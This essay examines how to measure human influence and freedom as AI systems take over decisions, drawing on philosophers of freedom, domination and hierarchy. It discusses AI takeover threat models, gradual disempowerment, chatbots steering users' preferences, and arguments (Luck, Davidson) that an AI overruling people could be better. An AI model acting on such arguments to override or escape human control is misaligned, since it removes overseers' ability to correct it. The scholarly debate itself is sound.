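The third axiom causes more trouble for influence. Suppose one commuter can travel only by train and another only in a blue car, so they have equal freedom by the first axiom. If both are then offered a red car as well, they still have equal freedom by the third axiom, but most people would say that the commuter with a train and a car has more choice than the one with two cars. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) partly solves this problem by treating two outcomes as one if a person would be indifferent between them under any preferences she might have. The two cars then count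 as one option if their colour could never matter to her. But someone still has to decide which preferences she might have, and if these include caring about colour, as many drivers do, the cars still count as two options.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proved that counting only options a reasonable person could want conflicts with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a good hospital to a dangerous one. Having both hospitals then offers more freedom than having only the dangerous one, because reasonable people would choose the good one, but exactly as much as having only the good one, because the dangerous one adds nothing. The good hospital alone therefore offers more freedom than the dangerous one alone, although under the first axiom they offer the same freedom. A researcher who leaves out worthless options has to drop that axiom or change the rule for adding options.

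Freedom can sometimes be compared without counting options. Basteck and Lojkine look at a person's *menu*, the set of outcomes she can bring about by stating different preferences while everyone else's stay the same. If her new menu contains everything in the old one and something more, she has gained freedom no matter how anyone values the options. But often each menu contains something the other lacks, so this comparison can't show which gives more freedom.

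### Two decisions, two weightings

Suppose a city uses software to decide benefit claims and to put people on a police watch list. Researchers record how often people get wrong decisions corrected within a month.

| | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong benefit refusals corrected | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong watch-list entries corrected | 60% | 40% |
| Average with 90% of the weight on benefits | 42% | 67% |
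| Average with 30% of the weight on benefits | 54% | 49% |

One researcher weights the two areas by number of cases and reports a large rise in human influence. Another weights them by how much harm an uncorrected error does and reports a fall. They agree on every figure in the first two rows. Even weighting by number of cases, which may look more neutral, assumes that a late payment matters as much as a wrongful arrest.

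If $w$ is the share of the weight on benefits, the average changes by

$$30w-20(1-w)=50w-20$$

percentage points. It rises if benefits get more than 40 per cent of the weight and falls if they get less.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the researcher divides up the decisions. With half the weight on each area, the average rises by 5 points. Suppose the researcher then splits benefits into housing, disability and child benefits, finds the same correction rates in each, and gives all four categories equal weight. Benefits now have 75 per cent of the weight, so the average rises by 17.5 points.

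The researcher also has to decide whose influence to count. Foreign residents may be a small share of the city's population but a large share of its watch list, so leaving them out could hide most of the decline. The researcher must also choose between measuring humanity's total influence and the median person's, and a measure such as POWER requires choosing which goals to average over.

Counting only *legitimate* influence would be worse. Carter warns against a similar move with freedom. If libertarians define freedom as the absence of violations of property rights, they can't then defend property rights by saying they increase freedom. Likewise, if a researcher decides that lobbying is illegitimate and leaves it out, the results will partly reflect that opinion. Recording the influence of lobbyists and voters separately would let readers judge for themselves whether lobbying is legitimate.

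### When somebody else shapes what people want

The city's researchers could agree on all the weights and still miss a loss of influence if AI changed what people wanted. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), distinguished three forms of power: winning an open dispute, keeping an issue from coming up, and shaping what others want so that no dispute arises. Lukes considered the third the deepest, and it is the hardest to observe because nobody complains.

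One of his examples comes from Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago introduced controls in 1949, but Gary, which depended on the company U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company delayed action mainly through its reputation for power, with little open lobbying. A researcher who studied only the disputes that reached Gary's council would have missed the company's influence.

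Lukes argued that people can't settle what counts as power without relying on their moral and political values. By his definition, one party has power over another when it affects the other against the other's interests, and people disagree about what those interests are. They are fairly easy to identify in the case of Gary, Indiana, since hardly anyone wants to breathe polluted air. It is much harder to say whether preferring an AI companion to his neighbours is in a lonely man's interests.

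The problem affects even simple measures. Suppose 60 of every 100 claimants want to speak to a human official, which the office doesn't allow, and the other 40 are happy with a chatbot. The office then gives 40 per cent of claimants what they want. If the chatbot persuades 50 of the 60 to prefer it, the figure rises to 90 per cent, though nobody has gained an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an older version of this puzzle, in which a perfectly contented slave can realise all of her desires. Some philosophers therefore define freedom by what people *might* want, not what they want now. By that standard the claimants are no freer, because they still can't speak to an official.

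But people change their minds for good reasons too, and the chatbot might be better than the officials. The philosopher John Christman tries to separate these cases by asking how people came to want something, without judging what they want. In his view, people are free in this respect if they knew of other reasonable options, weighed them rationally and could really have taken them. Desires produced by manipulation or deceit would fail this test.

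A researcher could try a version of it on the 50 claimants who changed their minds. She would explain how the chatbot had steered the conversation, give them the best case for speaking to an official, and ask again a week later. If 45 still preferred the chatbot, persuasion would probably not be a serious problem, but if only 10 did, most of the apparent gain would have come from the chatbot's influence. Asking whether they liked the conversation wouldn't work, since the users in *Who's in Charge?* often approved of conversations that had misled them.

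The researcher can run this test without saying which service is better, but she has to assume that informed second thoughts deserve more weight than first ones. Most people would accept that, though someone who values loyalty or faith above reflection might not. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a fair explanation of the chatbot's methods, and a clever enough explanation could itself manipulate people.

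### Claims that mix fact and value

Sugden concluded from problems like these that nobody can measure freedom in a value-neutral way. Carter replies in *Grounding Equal Freedom* that Sugden's argument conflates several ideas. A concept is *value-free* if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is *value-neutral* to the extent that it doesn't favour one ethical position over others. It is *value-independent* if someone can justify its definition without ethical reasons. Carter claims only that a measure of overall freedom should be value-free, and he accepts that people may have ethical reasons for choosing it.

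The share of wrong watch-list entries that people get corrected is close to value-free if the city's rules clearly define who belongs on the list. It is also fairly neutral, since people who want tougher or gentler policing could both use it. But it isn't value-independent, because researchers chose it because they considered wrongful suspicion serious. The weighted average includes another value judgement, so a claim like "automation reduced human influence in this city" depends on both facts and values.

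Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, calls such statements *mixed claims*. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she defines them as empirical claims in which the definition of at least one thing measured presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim, because measuring well-being requires some view of what is good for a person. Alexandrova doesn't want scientists to give up these claims, but she worries that they will bring in values without noticing, or impose them on people who don't share them. She therefore asks researchers to state their value assumptions openly, check whether their conclusions hold despite disagreement about those assumptions, and consult the people concerned.

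The city's researchers could easily publish both correction rates, state that the average rises if benefits get more than 40 per cent of the weight, and ask claimants and people on the watch list which errors do the most harm. Whether the 40 per cent threshold is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the police. A critic who prefers other weights can put them into the formula and see within seconds whether the average rises.

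Governments already rely on figures that depend on value judgements. An inflation rate, for example, depends on how much weight statisticians give to rent, food and air fares. They usually base the weights on total spending, which gives rich households more weight than poor ones. People who object to that can calculate inflation for pensioners or for the poorest fifth of households. Economists still test predictions about inflation, even though the rate depends on these choices.

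Stating the values openly doesn't settle every dispute. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying can agree that voters' influence over the law on it matters a great deal, so they could probably agree on its weight. But if it becomes easier for a majority to close a data centre, a socialist may call this a gain in the public's influence, while a libertarian may call it an intrusion on the owner. Researchers can report the influence of voters and owners separately, but they can't tell the two sides how much weight to give each. The disagreement would matter much less if voters and owners were both losing influence to AI systems, because their combined influence would then fall under any positive weights.

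### A panel to choose the indicators

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) shows what this might look like in practice. The proposed index would track how power shifts among academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. The researchers have published a framework but no scores.

The framework describes one actor's power over another by six features. Four are the first actor's resources, the means of using them, the parts of the second actor's behaviour that they affect, and how far they change the probability of each action. The other two are what the first actor gives up to exert influence and what the second gives up to comply. For example, if a new law raises the chance that a company publishes its safety tests from 30 to 90 per cent, the degree of the government's power over that action is 60 percentage points. A researcher would record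 separately that enforcing the law takes a staff of two hundred.

Kim and colleagues warn against reducing an actor's power to a single number, since an actor might have strong resources but weak means of using them. They also don't treat equal power as the goal, because they think governments should have more power than companies over regulation.

A panel of experts and representatives of the four groups would choose the indicators using the Delphi method. Members answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, repeating this until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity should make it harder for a famous professor or a large company to dominate. But the organisers choose the panel, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through existing contacts could fill it with people who think alike. They suggest correcting this with a second round of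 recruitment through open calls and other channels.

The index has a more serious limitation as a measure of gradual disempowerment, because it defines power as a relation among human actors. If companies, governments and citizens all lost influence to AI systems at the same rate, the disparities between them might not change. The index would be better at detecting power concentration than gradual disempowerment. Adding AI systems as a fifth group would help, but the definition also refers to the wants and intentions of whoever has the power. The panel would have to decide whether AI systems have wants and intentions, or rewrite the definition so that it doesn't depend on them.

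The panel could also hide disagreements that readers need to know about. Suppose it had to weight the city's two correction rates, and its members gave benefits weights from 20 to 60 per cent, with a median of 45. With the median weight, the index would show human influence rising by 2.5 points. The lowest weight would give a fall of 10 points, and the highest a rise of 10. The panel should publish that range next to the score.

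## Whether human influence matters when human values are bad

In 1860 humans held every position of power in the United States, and they kept nearly four million others in slavery. The country would have received the maximum score on a measure of humanity's total influence. So even if a panel found that human influence had fallen under every set of weights, people could still disagree about whether the fall was bad.

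To settle whether human influence matters when human values are bad, researchers have to judge whether results are good, which is different from whether people want them. For example, a country might allow forced labour on its farms, which would be a bad result even if most of its people wanted it.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **High human influence** | Voters ban forced labour | Voters allow forced labour |
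| **Low human influence** | An AI administration bans forced labour, and no vote can bring it back | An AI administration imposes forced labour, and no vote can end it |

Someone who cares only about results would rank the two bans equally, and both above forced labour, no matter who chose it.

Someone who values human influence as a means to good results would also consider what is likely to happen next. It is better for voters to allow forced labour than for an AI administration to impose it permanently, because the voters may change their minds. An AI administration that bans forced labour might also drop the ban one day, and nobody could stop it.

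Someone who values influence in itself would think people had lost something under the AI's ban, even if it lasted and everything else went well. That person still has to choose between an AI administration that bans forced labour and voters who allow it. Let $g$ be how much better a ban is than forced labour, and $v$ how much human influence is worth in itself. The AI's ban is better when $g>v$. Most people who value self-government would probably accept that $g>v$ here, because forced labour is so bad. They might not if the AI had only stopped voters from building an ugly town hall.

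### If only results count

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson gives human selfishness and incompetence as reasons to hand control to well-aligned AI. These flaws need different remedies. An AI can make up for incompetence by getting people what they want more reliably. But if a slaveholder in 1860 had owned a perfectly obedient AI, he would have used it to catch runaways. To correct his selfishness, the AI would have had to refuse him or give weight to the interests of the people he enslaved. Davidson's argument therefore depends on AI that does more than serve its owner's wishes. He suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. This would have helped enslaved people a great deal, but slaveholders would have decided who was allowed one.

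Davidson also describes how AI could make human values worse. In this scenario, companies gain an advantage by using AI systems that spend some of their time on aims of their own, and people adopt beliefs that excuse it, such as that they have no right to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. They stop caring about what happens in twenty years and choose AI systems that play down the danger. A growing share of the economy goes to activity that is worthless even by these people's own standards, while the people who object control a shrinking share. Davidson found this version of gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected. It would be a disaster to someone who cares only about results, but keeping people in charge would not prevent it, because their choices are part of the cause.

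Ben Garfinkel, who doubts that humanity has ever controlled its future, similarly argues that missing a rare chance to take control is bad only if the people alive at the time would have chosen a better future than the default one. Suppose the default future is worth 30, while people who took control would make permanent a future worth either 100 or −100. If $p$ is the probability that they choose well, taking control is worth $200p-100$ on average, which is more than 30 only if $p$ is above 65 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of $p$, but people who think it is 50 per cent should prefer to miss the chance.

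### Influence as a way to correct mistakes

In the RAND interview, Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity people need to set and pursue all their other values. This is a strong reason for anyone to want agency, but it applies equally to people with terrible values, such as slaveholders, who needed agency to keep slaves.

Another reason to leave decisions with people is that they know their own interests. A patient usually knows better than her doctor whether she would give up a year of life to be able to walk. This argument works best for decisions that mainly affect the person making them. Even if a slaveholder understands his own interests perfectly, that is no reason to let him decide for the people he has enslaved.

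A better defence of human influence over public decisions is that it lets people correct their mistakes, because this doesn't assume that they choose well the first time. The British Parliament protected the slave trade for generations, then abolished it in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. If a system that nobody could change had run the empire according to the values of 1750, neither law could have passed.

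Correction is much less reliable when the people in charge don't want it. In 1836 the US House of Representatives adopted a rule that set aside petitions against slavery without debate, and it kept similar rules until 1844. Politicians used their influence to block the usual way of pointing out a mistake, and slavery in the United States ended only after a civil war.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that in any decade when forced labour is legal, there is a probability $c$ that voters ban it. In any decade when it is illegal, there is a probability $r$ that they bring it back. In the long run, it is legal for a share of the time equal to

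$$\frac{r}{r+c}.$$

If $c$ is 10 per cent and $r$ is 2 per cent, forced labour is legal about 17 per cent of the time when voters decide. An AI administration with an 80 per cent chance of banning it permanently and a 20 per cent chance of imposing it permanently does slightly worse on average. But if the labourers can't vote and $c$ is only 4 per cent, forced labour is legal 33 per cent of the time when voters decide, and the AI administration does better on average. The long-run figures also leave out the wait for the first ban, which averages a century when $c$ is 10 per cent and 250 years when it is 4 per cent.

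One remedy is to let the labourers vote. Slavery looks like a case of high human influence only when we measure humanity's total influence, because the enslaved people had hardly any influence even over their own lives. The median person's influence might also fail to show this if most people were free, so researchers should also report the influence of the people who have least, which emancipation greatly increased.

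People harm some beings that can never vote. For example, farmers, shoppers and politicians decide how hens live, and hens cannot challenge those decisions. If an AI administration banned cages against the wishes of most voters, measured human influence would fall, even though the result might be good. Many voters do speak up for hens, but better treatment then depends on the sympathy of people who also want cheap eggs.

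*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) describes an extreme case of this problem. Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, imagines that a friendly, super-intelligent AI gives humanity technologies that make endless luxury possible. The luxury corrupts people, and to protect it they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has such an AI or might soon build one. In one version, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, the AI can overrule people and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though people in it have less freedom.

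The story is hard to disagree with, but in it the AI is guaranteed to be right. Real people would have to give an AI the power to overrule them before they knew how it would use that power. Suppose that in each century the AI had a 1 per cent chance of preventing an atrocity and a 2 per cent chance of mistakenly causing one just as bad. Giving it the power would then, on average, do more harm than good. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not be a good enough reason to reject it.

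### A kind master

Luck was replying to another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, who thinks that people would lose their freedom even under an AI that always treated them well. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Most research on making AI safe tries to ensure that the AI would be a kind owner, but Sparrow argues that people would still be its pets.

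The argument comes from republicanism, a tradition of thinking about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that one agent dominates another person in some choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. It can interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes, because she speaks only with his permission.

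Pettit gave a historical example in an interview with the magazine Persuasion. In the 1760s, the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists were therefore still subject to Parliament's power even though they no longer paid the tax.

Pettit thinks people need enough security in their basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This doesn't require protection from every possible interference. Power that people can effectively challenge is also compatible with freedom. Sparrow notes that citizens can dispute what a government does and, as a last resort, overthrow it. On this account, people who delegate decisions to AI don't acquire a master if they can still correct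 or remove it, but they do if it is too clever for anyone to overrule. Even an AI that was certain never to want to harm people would not satisfy Sparrow, because it still could. He would accept one that was unable to act against them, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence.

Luck objects that the same reasoning applies to God. Nobody could overrule a perfectly good and all-powerful God, so people who accept Sparrow's argument should hope no such God exists, which Luck expects many of them to find hard to accept. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children the care and intimacy they need without having some unchecked power over them. But Luck admits that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up and leave, whereas an AI that nobody could overrule might keep its power forever. Religious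 people could add that they trust God because they believe God is good by nature, and nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a product.

Gradual disempowerment raises a different difficulty for Pettit's account, because people might lose influence without anyone dominating them. Domination requires an agent that has the power to interfere and knows it. A group can be such an agent, as in Pettit's example of a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would support him if he told a customer to leave. But people who might combine against someone don't yet dominate that person. By the same reasoning, thousands of AI systems that firms bought separately would not dominate anyone just because they might combine one day.

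People in this position would still have a complaint that Pettit recognises. He mentions that a new technology can make hard-earned skills worthless without anybody intending harm. The state should then provide people with resources, partly so that others can't exploit their need by drawing them into contracts that leave them at somebody's mercy. If the state fails to do this, people have a complaint against it.

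### Protection from AI or from other people

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks Pettit's complaint about power is really a complaint about social hierarchy. In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), he proposes that many familiar moral claims depend on a claim against being the inferior of another natural individual, meaning a human being and not an organisation.

Someone can be an inferior without anyone interfering in their choices. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines a society in which drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers, but prejudice leads all of them to refuse Black people. No driver takes away anyone's options by declining to stop. But white people can get other people to help them and Black people can't, which is an objectionable difference in power. Kolodny thinks inequalities matter less if they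 are brief, easy to escape or limited to one part of life.

Pettit uses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* to show how the two accounts differ. Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora would no longer be Torvald's inferior in the relevant sense if he were entirely well-disposed towards her and regretted having this power. Pettit thinks Torvald would still dominate her until the law changed.

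The difference is even greater when the power belongs to a machine. Kolodny holds that only natural individuals, not artificial persons such as states and companies, can stand above or below one another. His point seems to extend to AI systems, in which case nobody can be an AI system's inferior, however powerful it is.

In the imaginary economy of one rich owner and nine other people, the nine would have a much stronger complaint about hierarchy if AI left nearly all spending to the owner. If AI systems instead halved everyone's share, humanity would lose half its influence, but inequality between people would not increase, because the owner would still have about seven times as much as each of the others.

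So this reason for valuing influence may justify protecting people from one another without giving humanity any claim to stay in control of AI. Kolodny also recognises claims to the resources for a fulfilling life and claims against invasion, and people could appeal to these if AI systems made them poor or attacked them. But they would have no complaint about inferiority if AI affected everyone equally and treated them well.

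This objection becomes serious only if people no longer direct AI systems. Kolodny describes the state, beneath its official trappings, as other people, and the same is true of an AI system that follows a company's orders. Someone who can't challenge the system's decisions is under the power of the executives who can.

Defenders of human control could then appeal to self-government. A climber who wants to reach a summit by her own efforts would not be satisfied if a helicopter dropped her there. Likewise, voters might want to end forced labour themselves, even if an AI administration would have made the same decision. But self-government gives people a claim to run their own affairs, and slaveholders were also controlling other people's lives. If measured influence fell because people had lost the power to enslave others, self-government would give no reason to regret the fall.

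### What people would lose in an AI takeover

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates the losses that people often group together as disempowerment. Adam Bales, a philosopher who wrote the paper at Oxford, considers AI systems that actively seize power, which is a different process from gradual disempowerment, but people could suffer the same losses either way. He distinguishes three:

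- **Domination**: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation**: people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, for example because they can't get food, shelter or company.
- **Disenfranchisement**: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

None of these follows automatically when AI becomes powerful. Gaining *power over* other people leaves them with less control, but someone can gain *power to* do things without reducing anyone else's control. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients she cures can do more too. Bales argues that AI systems would mainly seek *power to* achieve their goals, so showing that people would lose out requires a further argument.

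AI systems might control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. To do this, the systems would have to be strong enough to control people but not so strong that human workers were useless to them and human resistance harmless. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and isn't sure that it exists. Force would also have to work better than trade, and for countries it is often cheaper and safer to buy another country's goods than to invade for them.

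AI systems could also take resources that people need, even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to them. This depends on how many resources the systems' goals require. A system whose goal is to give advice about one share purchase in the next minute needs very few. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, without limit of time or scale, might always have a use for more. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and have such open-ended goals, but he thinks the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

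Incapacitation would be bad on almost any view, because people would live worse lives. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. Bales imagines that people keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would have no say over nearly all of the galaxy, but they might live as well as ever.

Bales leaves open whether this would be bad. It would depend partly on whether the AI civilisation was morally good, and on whether morality requires people to devote vast resources to doing good. If AI systems had moral status and far outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. But people could accept that and still have good reason not to create such systems. Bales also notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

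### Descendants with alien values

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether it matters that future decision-makers are human. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that future AI systems will be humanity's descendants rather than competing aliens, and that fighting our descendants for being strange is an evolutionary mistake. This argument is weak by itself, since what natural selection favours doesn't determine what people should want. Hanson's better argument is that the values of human descendants may also become very strange.

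The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's view as follows. People fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think the AI systems are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments or create a worthless future. Hanson thinks they are wrong about this and that the extra fear is a kind of prejudice against outsiders.

Hanson has two reasons. He expects AI systems to be fairly similar to people, because companies will design them to fit into jobs and social roles that people used to fill, and laws and social pressure will restrain them too. He also expects future humans to be very different from people today. Human values have changed greatly in the past, and he thinks that competition and chance caused more of this than careful reflection did, and that the same forces would keep changing values without AI.

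Carlsmith thinks the claim about similarity needs more argument. An AI system could do an accountant's job without having an accountant's values. Laws protect people today partly because nobody can break them with impunity, but that may change if AI systems have most of the physical power.

Carlsmith takes the claim about human descendants more seriously, but doubts that it supports Hanson's conclusion. If future people would create a worthless world, that is a reason to worry about them too, and perhaps to try to influence their values, but it doesn't make a worthless world created by AI any better.

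Hanson replies that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values for ever, so perhaps they should not try to fix the values of their own successors. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anybody is glad to have the values they have. If people accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be glad that nobody had prevented their creation.

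Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks would be glad of how things turned out, after learning and thinking more. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, preventing its abolition would have defeated his own deeper values. This supports leaving later generations free to improve on the present. But it assumes that reasons play some part in how values change, which Hanson downplays. If the Greeks would still have been horrified after full reflection, their example seems to give no reason to be relaxed about the future. Carlsmith is nevertheless somewhat uncomfortable with trying to control what future people value, and thinks people who work on AI should take that discomfort seriously.

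Strange values need not be dangerous. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers the worry that other people's descendants will be richer than one's own and outbid them for houses with sea views. Anyone with this worry should hope the richer descendants have different tastes, because people who prefer mountains won't bid for the coast. But AI systems with almost any goal would need land and electricity, so different tastes may not stop them from competing with humans for both. Hanson himself notes that most horses could not earn enough to pay for their keep.

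The dispute shows that no measure of human influence captures whether humans use that influence well. Suppose that by 2500 human descendants control everything and care only about making paperclips. Human influence would still be 100 per cent, but it would be zero if AI systems with the best values of people today were in control instead. Someone who thinks the first future is better has to explain what is valuable about humans making the decisions.

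### When a fall would be a catastrophe

A large fall in measured influence means something different depending on why influence matters.

| Why influence matters | What a large fall would show | What would make it a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Only for its results | Nothing by itself | AI-run institutions produce far worse results than people would have |
| To correct mistakes | People are less able to put serious mistakes right | Terrible mistakes happen, and neither people nor AI systems correct them |
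| As self-government or freedom from a master | People have already lost something valuable, if the influence was over their own lives | The loss covers their most important choices, lasts, and outweighs any better results |
| To prevent hierarchy between people | Nothing, unless some people lost more than others | A few people gain lasting power over the rest |

Suppose winners' election pledges were once fulfilled 30 percentage points more often than losers', and that gap shrank to 5 while AI administrations raised incomes and closed the cruellest farms. Davidson could reasonably call this progress. Boudreaux would have reason to ask whether voters could still stop an administration that began to do harm. Pettit would have reason to object even if no administration ever did harm, at least if the administrations were agents that knew their own power. Kolodny's concern would depend on whether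 some people could still give the administrations orders.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* claims that permanently losing influence would be a catastrophe even for prosperous people. Agreeing with this requires believing either that influence is extremely valuable in itself or that the prosperity would not last without it, and neither belief follows from measurements of human influence.

People who can't decide between these views have a reason to avoid permanent handovers. If they keep control now, they can usually hand it over later, but they may never get it back from an AI administration that no vote can remove. Waiting also harms people, and they may have no say in how long the wait lasts. For example, if voters take a century to ban forced labour, several generations of labourers will live and die under it.
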